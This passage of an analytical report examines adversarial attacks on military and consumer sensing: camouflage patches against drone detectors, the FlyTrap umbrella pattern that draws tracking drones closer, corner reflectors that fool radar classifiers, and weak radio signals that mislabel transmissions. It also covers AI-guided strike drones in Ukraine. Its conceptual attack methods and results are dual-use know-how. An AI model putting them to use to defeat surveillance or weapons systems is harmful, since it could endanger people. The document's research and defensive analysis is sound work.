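A drone usually films a vehicle for more than one frame, so a patch has to hide the vehicle in every frame to prevent detection. Suppose a patch hides the vehicle in 70% of frames and the drone films ten. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the vehicle in all ten would be $0.7^{10}=0.028$, so the detector would have a 97% chance of finding it at least once.

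Zhang and colleagues used this advantage to argue against patches. They predicted that even if a patch worked 99% of the time, the detector would identify a moving vehicle once every 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. They considered this enough for good software to track the vehicle.

Consecutive video frames are correlated, however. The distance, angle and light hardly change in a thirtieth of a second, so a patch that worked in one frame will probably work in the next. van Lier and colleagues trained their detector on only two frames per second because neighbouring frames "do not contain new information". Ten consecutive frames therefore give the defender far fewer than ten independent chances to detect the vehicle.

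Suppose the patch still hides the vehicle in 70% of frames overall, but whenever it works in one frame it has a 98% chance of working in the next. The chance that it works in all ten is now

$$0.7\times0.98^{9}=0.58$$

and the detector finds the vehicle with a probability of only 42%. It would need about 160 frames, or a little over five seconds, to get back to 97%. If all ten frames were identical, the probability would be 30%, the same as for a single frame.

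The 3.3-second figure has the same weakness. A patch that works in 99% of frames might fail in one frame every 3.3 seconds, or it might fail for a whole second and then work for the next 99, which gives a vehicle plenty of time to reach cover.

A single detection may not be enough to justify an alert, because detectors produce false alarms. If the software requires three detections in ten frames, the probability of an alert falls from 97% to 62%, even when the frames are independent. Software that tracks an object between frames can use each detection more effectively, but attackers can target the tracker as well.

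The drone's operator gains most from frames that differ from one another. A surveillance drone can get them by circling the vehicle, changing height or zooming. Zhang and colleagues also recommend analysing each image at several sizes, since a patch is unlikely to work at all of them. A drone diving straight at a vehicle has fewer options, because its view changes mainly in scale and most of that change comes in the last second or two.

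## An umbrella that misleads drones following a person

In the tests with patches on cars, the software only reported what it found in the picture. A drone that follows a person also acts on that output, and each movement changes the next picture. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, used this loop to draw consumer drones towards someone holding a patterned umbrella. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack, which the researchers presented in February 2026 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a leading security conference. NASA and the US National Science Foundation funded the work.

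### How a drone keeps its distance

The user selects a person on the controller's screen, and the software stores that part of the image as a template. In each later frame, a neural network called a tracker searches the area around the person's last position for a match. It proposes several boxes with confidence scores and outputs the highest-scoring one. Unlike a detector, which looks for any person, a tracker has to find the same person again.

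The flight controller turns the drone, moves it sideways or changes its height to keep the box in the centre of the picture. It flies forward or backward to keep the box at its original size. According to Xie and colleagues, this is the most common way for such drones to hold their distance. It relies on the geometry of a simple camera, in which an object of height $s$ at distance $d$ has an image

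$$p=\frac{f\,s}{d}$$

pixels tall, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If $p$ stays constant, so does $d$, provided that the box always contains the same object.

Suppose $f$ is 1,000 and the drone follows a person 1.8 metres tall from 12 metres away, so the tracker's box is 150 pixels tall. The person opens the umbrella and hides behind it, and the box shrinks to fit a part of the pattern only 0.6 metres tall. The box is now 50 pixels tall, as it would be if the person were 36 metres away, so the controller responds as if the person had moved away. In this example, each correction moves the drone closer by a quarter of the apparent distance beyond 12 metres.

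| | True distance | Height of the box | Distance implied by the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the umbrella opens | 12 m | 150 pixels | 12 m |
| Umbrella open | 12 m | 50 pixels | 36 m |
| After one correction | 6 m | 100 pixels | 18 m |
| After two | 4.5 m | 133 pixels | 13.5 m |
| After three | 4.1 m | 145 pixels | 12.4 m |

The drone settles at 4 metres, where the box is 150 pixels tall again, although the person has not moved. In general,

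$$d_{\text{final}}=d_{\text{start}}\times\frac{s_{\text{box}}}{s_{\text{person}}}$$

The drone will come closer still only if its tracker switches to a smaller part of the pattern during the approach. If the tracker switched to a detail 0.15 metres tall, the drone would approach to 1 metre. Xie and colleagues call this progressive distance-pulling. As with the roof patches, they optimise the pattern over many simulated views, but from a series of shrinking distances. The optimisation also raises the tracker's confidence scores, because controllers ignore boxes with low scores.

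Earlier attacks on trackers mostly made them lose the subject, which an operator can fix by selecting the person again. But if a drone comes within reach, the operator may lose it permanently.

### White-box tests

Xie and colleagues first attacked four publicly available trackers with full knowledge of each. Three were versions of SiamRPN, which uses convolutional networks, and the fourth was MixFormer, a transformer. The researchers filmed four people on grass, in car parks, on bare ground and on a road, from up to 20 metres away, and added the patterns digitally. A frame counted as a success if the tracker's box lay inside the umbrella, was small enough and had a high enough confidence score. The figures below are success rates averaged over lenient and strict limits for size and confidence.

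| Tracker | Photograph of the person on the umbrella | FlyTrap without the progressive step | Full FlyTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3% | 42.0% | 78.7% |
| SiamRPN (AlexNet) | 37.2% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| SiamRPN (ResNet) | 24.9% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
| SiamRPN (MobileNet) | 35.5% | 32.1% | 49.1% |
| Average | 36.0% | 33.9% | 53.6% |

The middle version stands in for earlier attacks that shrink a tracker's box. Xie and colleagues did not run those attacks in their original form, so the table mainly shows how much the progressive step helps. An ordinary photograph did slightly better than the middle version.

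The photograph was much less effective in unfamiliar conditions. With a new person in a new place, it scored 12.6%, compared with 34.0% for FlyTrap. When only the person was new, the photograph scored 15.0% and FlyTrap scored 56.6%.

Xie and colleagues suggest that a score of 50% can already mean halving the drone's distance. This seems too generous, because their size limit applies to the box's area, while the distance depends on its height. A box with half the umbrella's area has about 71% of its height. If the umbrella looked as tall as the person, the drone would only approach to about 71% of its original distance.

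For the physical test, the researchers had umbrellas printed and built their own drone. Someone carried the drone forward rather than flying it, for safety and to make distances easier to measure, and stopped when the tracking box regained its original size. The researchers repeated this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. They counted how often the drone came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, and within 0.5 metres, close enough to hit with the umbrella.

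Every umbrella brought the drone within 9 metres in every run, but some runs started closer than that, so the collision test is more informative. In that test, progressive patterns brought the drone within 0.5 metres in every run against the two trackers tested, and the other patterns never did. This is good evidence for the progressive design, though the person and place were the same as in training, and the drone was carried by hand, so it didn't tilt or overshoot as it would in flight.

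UC Irvine (2026) said the attack can work in varied weather and lighting. Xie and colleagues varied brightness and contrast in simulation but report no comparison of flights in sun, cloud or rain. In simulation, the attack still worked with an aiming error of about 10 degrees but was much weaker at 30.

### Three drones on sale

The tests on commercial products were black-box, since the researchers did not know which trackers the drones used. Each drone made ten flights.

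| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 6 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 8 |

The 6-metre limit is the range of a known attack that shines light into a drone's paired depth cameras. Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

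On one flight, the Mini 4 Pro's display showed the tracking box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flew forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5, as the explanation predicts. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, so hiding the person was not enough to mislead the drone.

Only one of the patterned umbrellas worked on these drones. Xie and colleagues had made it against MixFormer without the progressive step, and its pattern resembles a small standing person. None of the commercial results therefore came from the progressive design, which had caused every white-box collision. Progressive patterns had also done worse in digital tests on trackers they were not made for, averaging only 4.0%, compared with 13.1% for the others and 18.2% for the MixFormer pattern.

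A photograph of the person had averaged 32.5% on the three SiamRPN trackers. The researchers had tuned its size but had not optimised it against any of the trackers. They report no flights with a printed photograph. The umbrella may have misled the commercial drones because its pattern was adversarial, or simply because it showed a person smaller than the real one. Adversarial training might help in the first case, but the second would require another way of measuring distance.

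### Defences and the manufacturers' answer

Xie and colleagues tested three published defences that look for inconsistencies, and adapted the attack to them. The tests used the public trackers, not the commercial drones.

PercepGuard checks whether the last ten boxes have the shape and movement of a pedestrian. It caught 60.7% of the basic attacks, but only 2.8% after the researchers optimised the pattern to produce boxes with human proportions. VisionGuard looks for abrupt changes in the drone's own motion. In a simulated flight, it missed the attack at every setting tried, including those that raised false alarms during normal tracking.

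VOGUES compares the tracker's box with a separate person detector's output and an estimate of the person's pose. It raised an alarm for 88.8% of basic attacks, 52.4% of adapted ones and 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas. Xie and colleagues treat this as a success for the attack, because a useful drone has to tolerate ordinary umbrellas. A cautious owner might disagree, since a drone that refused to move closer during an alarm would resist many of the adapted attacks, and hesitating near umbrellas seems a minor drawback.

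The researchers knew of no adversarial training or certified defence designed for trackers. One existing defence cleans each frame with repeated gradient calculations, which the researchers considered too slow for a drone in flight.

DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, suggests checking the camera against GPS, motion sensors or depth sensors. A depth sensor could show that the person stood still, but GPS and motion sensors cannot do so by themselves because they measure the drone's movement. The camera's angle would also help on flat ground. From a height of 6 metres, a person 12 metres away is 30 degrees below the horizon, while one 36 metres away is about 10 degrees below. If the box shrinks to a third of its height but the angle stays at 30 degrees, the person has not walked away. This check would be of little use to a drone hovering at head height.

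The researchers told DJI and HoverAir about the weakness before publishing. According to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), a Military.com article, DJI confirmed receiving the findings but declined to discuss the uses described because its products "are not intended for military purposes". Neither company appears to have announced a fix. In May, DJI (2026) published an outside security assessment that found no problems above low risk. It covered the software, hardware and radio links of two other models, so it doesn't show whether the Mini 4 Pro still follows the umbrella.

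### Evading the police or stopping a stalker

Xie and colleagues describe both criminal and lawful uses. A suspect could escape a police drone, or a smuggler could bring down a border patrol drone. Whoever captures a drone can also take it apart to look for further weaknesses. A person being stalked by drone could capture it and use its flight logs to identify the pilot. Interviewed by Magill (2026) for *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own*, Alfred Chen, one of the research leaders, called the discovery a "double-edged sword" and spoke of self-protection for ordinary people.

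The protective use is plausible but difficult, because the victim must notice the drone, have the right umbrella to hand and aim it well. Xie and colleagues also mention drones that carry explosives. Pulling one of those closer could kill the person holding the umbrella.

### What would carry over to a military drone

FlyTrap made commercial drones fly the wrong way, so it is closer than the stop-sign study to what DARPA wants SABER to test. But the attack relies on the drone judging distance by the size of the box it draws around its target, and a military drone may not do that.

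A laser rangefinder would measure 4 metres when the box implied 12. A thermal camera would probably not detect the printed figure, because the ink and the cloth around it are at nearly the same temperature, though the umbrella might still hide the person's body heat. Antipov (2026) reports in *Бежать теперь бесполезно* ("Running is now useless") on drones that use cameras and other sensors to chase a person through dense forest without GPS or an operator. A drone that steers between trees has to judge its distance from them, and could use the same measurements to check the box.

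Extra sensors help only if the software can handle disagreements between them. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, list several attacks on trackers that combine different kinds of images. They also found a weakness in newer trackers for small drones. These trackers save computing power by skipping layers of the network when a frame looks easy. A tiny change to the image can reverse a decision to skip, which makes the output jump instead of shifting slightly. Their attack alters the digital image, so an opponent would need access to the video inside the drone.

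A human operator could notice the drone approaching an umbrella and take over, if the radio link worked and there was time. At 5 metres per second, a drone covers the 8 metres in the example in 1.6 seconds, but pulling it from 100 metres away to a third of that distance would take more than 13 seconds.

Greater distance also makes the pull less useful. A surveillance drone drawn in from 1 kilometre to 333 metres would still be far beyond the reach of a net gun. In the camera tests, the printed umbrellas worked well at 20 metres and might work at 30 or 40. A zoom lens could extend that range, but the drone would still close the same proportion of the distance.

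A strike drone, unlike one that follows a person, is meant to reach its target. If it steers only by keeping the box around the target in the centre of the picture, shrinking the box without moving it does not change the drone's course. FlyTrap therefore offers no protection against this kind of steering. Some drones in Ukraine already use onboard guidance for the last part of an attack. FlyTrap also does not affect drones that navigate by landmarks, one of the kinds of intruder that Sony's patent aims to disrupt.

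The target of a strike drone would gain more from making the tracker follow something else. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) did this to a commercial drone by using sound to disturb the motion sensor that steadies its camera. The camera drifted, and the tracker switched to another person or lost its subject in 95.5% of real-world tests. The most reliable version of the attack requires attaching a small device to the drone beforehand, which an opponent could seldom do to a military aircraft.

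## Deceiving radar and radio classifiers

Armies also watch the ground with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes pictures from radio echoes, and they use software to identify radio signals. To deceive either system, an opponent has to change the radio waves that reach the receiver, so a printed pattern has no effect.

### An image made of echoes

A SAR aircraft or satellite sends microwave pulses towards the ground and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. Telling apart two objects at the same distance is harder, because it requires a narrow beam and therefore a large antenna. At 9.6 GHz (a wavelength of 3.1 cm), a 1-metre antenna produces a beam about 156 metres wide at a distance of 5 km.

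SAR solves this by moving. As the aircraft flies past, its distance to each point on the ground changes in a slightly different way. A computer combines the echoes from a whole stretch of flight, shifting them so that those from one point line up and reinforce each other while the rest mostly cancel. It repeats this for every point. The stretch of flight works like one very long antenna, and the smallest separation it can resolve is

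$$\delta=\frac{\lambda R}{2L}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $R$ the distance and $L$ the length of the stretch. Resolving 0.3 metres at 5 km takes 260 metres of flight, or about five seconds at 50 metres per second. At 1,200 pulses per second, more than 6,000 echoes contribute to every pixel.

SAR works at night because it supplies its own illumination, and it works through cloud because the droplets are much smaller than the radar's wavelength and hardly disturb the pulses. This makes it useful for mapping floods, which often come with cloud. Calm water reflects the pulses away from the radar and appears dark. Ships usually appear as bright spots on the sea, so coastguards can look for smugglers with the same kind of image that navies use to look for warships.

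An object's appearance in a radar image depends heavily on the viewing angle. A flat steel plate reflects a pulse like a mirror, so the radar receives an echo only if the plate faces it. A tank appears as a cluster of bright spots with a dark shadow behind it, and turning the tank by a few degrees can remove some spots and create others.

### Why changing pixels is unrealistic

An opponent can't change chosen pixels directly without access to the computer that forms the image. An object placed on the ground changes thousands of radar echoes, and the imaging software turns those changes into a spot whose shape the opponent can't freely choose.

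Goodwin, Brown and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which works mainly for the US military, made their attacks somewhat more realistic in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (2018) by altering the simulated radar signal before turning it into an image. US Air Force researchers have altered pixels in one dataset and the raw signal in another, according to Majumder's *Adversarial ML Radar Literature* (2024). But an altered signal, like altered pixels, may not correspond to any real object. Goodwin and colleagues recognised this and hoped to limit later attacks to features that an opponent could add to a target, such as bolts, grooves and antennas.

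Corner reflectors are a simpler option. Each consists of three metal plates that meet at right angles, and a pulse that bounces off all three returns the way it came. Sailors mount them on small boats to make them visible to ships' radars. For square plates with sides of length $a$, the strongest echo corresponds to a radar cross-section of

$$\sigma=\frac{12\pi a^4}{\lambda^2}$$

With 30 cm plates and a wavelength of 3.1 cm, the radar cross-section is about 313 square metres, the same as that of a metal sphere 20 metres across.

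### Four reflectors and an unknown viewing angle

Earlier studies simulated attacks with reflectors, but assumed that the attacker knew the radar's direction and could aim the reflectors at it. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a study funded by the US Air Force, instead looked for a fixed arrangement of reflectors on and around a vehicle that would mislead a classifier whatever the radar's direction.

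Their physical model follows a pulse along fifteen possible paths in each reflector: three with one bounce, six with two and six with three. It then puts the combined echo through the same processing steps as a real SAR system and adds the resulting spots to a real radar image of the vehicle. The addition relies on the approximation

$$O(S+\tilde S)\approx O(S)+O(\tilde S)$$

where $O$ is the imaging process, $S$ the original scene and $\tilde S$ the reflectors. This lets the program test thousands of arrangements without simulating the vehicle.

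Each reflector gives a strong echo over a quarter of a circle, so four of them facing directions 90 degrees apart cover every side. The remaining choices are two coordinates and a tilt for each reflector and one compass direction for the whole set, which makes 13 numbers. A genetic algorithm searches for the values that most increase the classifier's average loss over many views, by repeatedly combining and varying the best arrangements found so far.

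The images came from MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten vehicle types, which DARPA and the Air Force produced in the 1990s. The main target was AConvNet, a network designed for radar images, which had 99.6% accuracy. The fooling rate is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies once the reflectors are added.

| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the viewing angle | Fooling rate |
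|---|---|---|
| 4, placed at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| 3, optimised | Nothing | 40.7% |
| 4, optimised | Nothing | 69.1% |
| 8, optimised | Nothing | 82.2% |
| 1, optimised | Correct to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 1, optimised | Everything | Up to 99.2% |

The 99.2% is a best case, because Lemeire and colleagues optimised the reflector for a single image and tested it on that image. The 69.1% is an average over all ten vehicles and many angles, so it is much more relevant to an opponent who doesn't know where the radar will be. The low rate for random placement shows that the bright spots alone do little harm.

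These rates apply when the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier. Lemeire and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer among AConvNet and four general-purpose image networks. Arrangements made against AConvNet fooled AlexNet, one of the four, 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Those made against the other networks were less effective when used on a different network, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool whatever the source of the attack. Improving transfer to unknown models remains future work.

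All of these attacks were simulations, and Lemeire and colleagues know of no study that has demonstrated one against a radar in flight. Their model leaves out echoes that bounce between a reflector and the vehicle's hull, and it doesn't account for the fact that the vehicle may block the radar's view of a reflector on its far side. MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, so the researchers had to assume how bright a reflector would look beside a vehicle. In the field, an opponent would need to know the radar's technical settings and place each reflector precisely. Reflectors at some of the computed positions might block a gun sight, and any on the ground would stay behind when the vehicle drives away.

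A successful attack may also achieve little. All ten labels in MSTAR are vehicles, so misreading a T-72 tank as a T-62 counts as a success, though few commanders would treat the two differently. The reflectors also make the scene brighter, which could help a detector that searches for bright objects. They would be most useful for making a valuable vehicle look like a less valuable one, but that requires a specific wrong label, and SAIPAS is designed only to produce a wrong label of any kind.

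### Making radar recognition more robust

Goodwin and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish simulated cylinders, cones, domed cylinders and hourglass shapes. They measured robustness as the smallest change that altered the label, relative to the size of the image signal. An ordinary classifier had a robustness of 2.01% and an accuracy of 89.6%. Adversarial training raised robustness to 2.13% but lowered accuracy to 87.1%. Adding a penalty that kept similar targets close together inside the network gave a robustness of 2.24% and an accuracy of 88.9%. The stated uncertainty of the 2.24% figure was 0.26 percentage points, about as large as the improvement over the ordinary classifier.

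The simulated radar worked at 24 GHz, a frequency car radars have also used, and Goodwin and colleagues mention cars, pedestrians and obstacles among the things radar can classify. A car maker could use the same training methods. However, a car's radar detects most objects for only a few seconds and from a narrow range of angles, so a reflector placed to mislead it wouldn't have to work from every side.

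More recent adversarial training has produced much higher accuracy. In *ARMOR: Robust and Efficient CNN-Based SAR ATR*, which is unrelated to the camera defence of the same name, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained networks small enough for a satellite. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Their most robust network classified 94.8% of clean MSTAR images correctly and 83.8% under attack. Storing its weights at lower precision reduced robustness by less than half a percentage point, so the loss that Vassilev and colleagues warn of can be small.

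The same kind of network did much worse on ships. Trained on only 500 images of five ship classes, it correctly classified 52.1% of clean images and 41.8% of images under attack. A coastguard using it would misidentify nearly half the ships even without an attack, so more and better training images would probably help more than further protection against attacks.

The MSTAR figures may make classifiers look better than they are. All the images of each vehicle type show the same scene, so a network can partly recognise the vehicle by the ground around it. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) uses the term "negative robustness" for this problem, in which a classifier can withstand changes to the target because it relies on the background and has not learned much about the target. Such a classifier could fail if the vehicle moved to another field. A fair test would use images from places not in the training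 data.

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the dependence on viewing angle as a defence. A generative model produces ten versions of a single radar image, as if taken from other angles. The classifier labels all ten, and the most common label becomes the final answer. The method resembles randomised smoothing, but varies the viewpoint instead of adding random noise. In one set of tests, the attacker added false scatterers, bright spots designed to look like physically plausible reflections.

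| False scatterers | No defence | Vote over noisy copies | Vote over ten generated views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| 1 | 59.2% | 62.9% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 33.5% | 33.8% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 30.5% | 27.6% | 85.6% |

The improvement is large, but the attacker did not know about the defence. An adaptive attacker could look for scatterers that persist in the generated views, and Brignac and colleagues leave that test to future work. The generative model was also trained on MSTAR, and might redraw an unfamiliar vehicle as one of the ten in that dataset. Real images from several directions would be better evidence than ten views generated from a single attacked image, if the aircraft has time to collect them.

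### A weak signal that changes the label

A radio receiver records a signal as a series of number pairs that describe the wave's strength and phase over time. Neural networks can use these numbers to identify the modulation (the way the wave encodes data), the protocol, such as Wi-Fi or 5G, or the individual transmitter. Armies can use these classifiers to sort an opponent's transmissions, and civilian networks can use them to share spectrum, for example by checking whether Wi-Fi or a mobile network is using a channel in the 5 GHz band.

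Drowning out a signal with ordinary jamming takes a lot of power. A signal designed to fool a classifier can be much weaker because it only has to push the classifier's scores in the wrong direction, as in the linear example with 10,000 pixels. The message remains readable. According to *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025), the receiver can still find the start of a transmission when the added signal is weaker than the original.

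Krunz, Zhang and Ditzler (2022), in *Application of Adversarial Machine Learning in Protocol and Modulation Misclassification*, compared the two approaches in a simulation partly funded by the US Army. Their classifier had to distinguish Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals, so guessing would give about 33% accuracy. These are the results at the highest attack strength they tested.

| Interference | Classifier's accuracy |
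|---|---|
| Random noise | 90.5% |
| Chosen signal, attacker knows everything | 10.8% |
| Chosen signal, attacker received the training signals over a different channel | 33.2% |
| Chosen signal, attacker uses a different type of network | 42.3% |

Even a poorly informed attacker did far more damage than noise. But Krunz and colleagues assumed the attacker was close enough for its chosen signal to reach the classifier essentially unchanged.

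### Timing and the radio channel

A radio wave arrives later if it travels further. In the linear example, the chosen changes lowered the score by 5. If the attacker's wave arrives out of step by an angle $\varphi$, the score falls by only about

$$5\cos\varphi$$

In the 5 GHz band, the wavelength is 6 cm. If the attack signal travels an extra 1.5 cm, it arrives a quarter of a cycle out of step and has no effect. An extra 3 cm reverses the effect, so the attack helps the classifier. Reflections from buildings and movement of either antenna constantly change the path length, so an attacker needs a signal that works for many delays, much like a roof pattern designed to work from many angles.

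The attacker also has to transmit at the right moment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, studied a system that recognises small wireless devices by tiny manufacturing flaws in their transmitters. Each transmission starts with eight identical sections. The simulated attacker listened to two of them to synchronise, waited up to a further millisecond and then added one fixed signal designed to work on any transmission. This was less effective than covering the whole transmission but more effective than sending the signal without synchronising, and increasing the signal's power made up for much of the loss.

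In the most realistic setting, the attacker used different devices and a different type of network from the defender. An added signal with about 1.6% of the original's power made the system misidentify 81.7% of transmissions, compared with about 0.4% for noise of the same power. Ma and colleagues used real recordings but added the attack digitally, after the receiver's usual processing, so they left out much of how the air and the receiver would alter it.

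Timing mattered less in an experiment with real radios. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the attack was only moderately less effective when a separate, unsynchronised transmitter sent it. The antennas were in line of sight, which is easier than transmitting across a city or a forest. Disguising one's own signal is easier still, because the sender can add the adversarial changes before transmission, which keeps them synchronised with the message.

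Adversarial training offers some protection. Krunz and colleagues found that it helped most when the defender trained against attacks as strong as the attacker's, and that training against strong attacks reduced accuracy under the weakest ones. In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou, a Chinese military university, published an alternative in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*. Using only clean signals, they trained a network to restore each signal to its clean form before classification.

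The method outperformed adversarial training and needed about a twelfth of the training time. It correctly identified which of 24 types of modulation was used in only 70.0% of clean signals, and in 37.1% under the strongest version of the repeated-step attack from Mądry and colleagues. A variant of that attack reduced accuracy to 22.8%. AutoAttack, which is normally stronger than the repeated-step attack, reduced accuracy slightly less at every strength. This suggests that the attacks were not adapted to the restoring network, and an attacker who accounted for it might reduce accuracy further.

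## Jamming and decoys in the war in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both armies mostly jam each other's drone links with noise, a cruder method than fooling a radio classifier with a weak, carefully shaped and timed signal. This jamming has pushed them towards drones that use a camera and an onboard computer to finish an attack. Both sides also try to mislead cameras, radars and the people watching the screens, mainly with cheap materials such as paint, tyres, foam and foil.

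### Losing the pilot in the last 300 metres

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on interviews with dozens of officials and manufacturers. It describes two kinds of Russian jammers. Portable jammers protect an area of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, and larger ones with their own generators disrupt signals over much wider areas. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

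A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 12.5 seconds to cover the last 250 metres. In that time, a lorry travelling at 40 km/h moves about 140 metres, so a drone that kept its last heading would miss. The jammer has much less effect if the drone can lock onto the lorry from outside the jammed area and follow it.

Russia has taken the same approach. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target after an operator has chosen it. Its developers announced serial production in May 2025. According to the publication Trench Art, AI guidance reached Ukrainian FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range "middle strike" drones in 2026.

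The main alternative to onboard vision is control through a fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The pilot also watches the target until impact, so a pattern that fools only a computer would be useless against such a drone.

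### From the pilot's click to the impact

CSIS describes the steps of an attack with VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system. Before the flight, the pilot enters a PIN code to unlock the targeting function, so that an opponent who captures the drone can't simply switch it on. The pilot then flies towards the target area while the screen shows how strong the signal is compared with the noise. If jamming disrupts the link, cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area.

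Once the target is visible, the pilot confirms it and activates the lock. The onboard computer then flies the drone to the selected point. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, such as steering towards thinner armour.

The simplest tracking software stores a small group of pixels and searches for them in each new frame. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a more elaborate module for about $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the company's founder, told the Kyiv Independent for *AI drones in Ukraine* that recognising the object helps the drone keep its lock when a vehicle drives through shadow or past a line of trees. Software that only matches pixels tends to lose the target in those conditions.

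In all of these systems, a person has already chosen the target, so the software may not need to identify it as a tank. An attack that changes a classifier's label from "tank" to "lorry" could therefore leave the drone's course unchanged.

### What the success rates count

CSIS estimates that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. Azhnyuk says preliminary results from one brigade showed a similar rise for his own product, from 20% to 80%. CSIS interviewed Azhnyuk, so the two estimates may partly share a source. Both rest on reports from users and makers rather than on controlled trials.

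CSIS adds that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is probably the same estimate in another form. If each drone succeeds with probability $p$, a unit needs $1/p$ drones per hit on average, or 8.3 drones at 12% and 1.3 at 75%.

The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. For those pilots, a 75% rate would be roughly a doubling. In Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of a Forbes article about AI drones, a Ukrainian drone commander who goes by "Michael" said that a skilled pilot with good equipment could match the 80% that developers claimed. He said his own unit's tests of the technology had been "quite inconclusive".

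Some of the disagreement may come from whether people measure success against all the drones launched or only those that locked onto a target. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 50 fail before the pilot can lock onto anything, and 40 of the remaining 50 hit. The success rate is 80% for locked drones but 40% for launched ones. A maker of guidance modules has good reason to prefer the first figure, while a commander who has to replace the drones will care more about the second.

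Comparing this year's drones with last year's would not settle the matter either, because jamming and other defences keep changing. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, told Euromaidan Press that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. In a fair test, the same pilots would fly drones with and without the software in the same week, with the drone for each mission chosen at random.

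Still, AI guidance seems very likely to have some benefit. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot described hitting what appeared to be a tank 20 km away and said this would have been impossible without the extra guidance. Ukraine also keeps buying the technology, starting with 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

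### Summer leaves, smoke and cheap cameras

Michael said that the software could lock onto only targets that stood out clearly from their background, and that summer was especially difficult. The software also struggled to track soldiers in woodland. Many FPV drones have low-resolution cameras, so a distant vehicle covers few pixels. CSIS also lists fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense towns as problems. The US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) has pointed out that following a sports car with a consumer drone is much easier than locking onto a camouflaged target in smoke.

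The Kyiv Independent described a test in western Ukraine in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every angle and a cheap attack drone had to find the car from those pictures. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before correcting itself and reaching the car without help. In combat, it might have been shot down before it recovered.

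Most of these failures are problems of natural robustness, though an army can also create them on purpose by laying smoke or parking under trees. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) assembled 303 photographs of military vehicles under foliage, nets and multi-spectral covers, which are designed to work against several kinds of sensor. Most were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles usually remained easy to see, but similar types were hard to tell apart because the covers hid their distinguishing details.

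Confusing a soldier with a civilian is a more serious error than mistaking one armoured vehicle for another. Kate Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian software could tell a tank from a person but could not reliably distinguish Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones, or soldiers from civilians. She blamed this partly on training footage from cheap analogue cameras.

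CSIS is less clear about decoys. It says that AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but also that decoys and camouflage confound recognition algorithms. The two claims can be true of different decoys, but without test results, the first is better treated as a hope of the developers CSIS interviewed.

### Inflatable jets, tyres and zebra stripes

Both armies use decoy equipment. Russia has used inflatable fighter jets and fake T-72 tanks, according to United24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*, which also mentions mock Starlink terminals meant to draw fire away from real communications equipment. Some Ukrainian decoys copy the real object's heat and radar signature as well as its shape.

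*The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* notes that Russia claimed to have destroyed more US-made HIMARS rocket launchers than Ukraine had received. Russian forces may have hit decoys they believed were real, or officials may have exaggerated.

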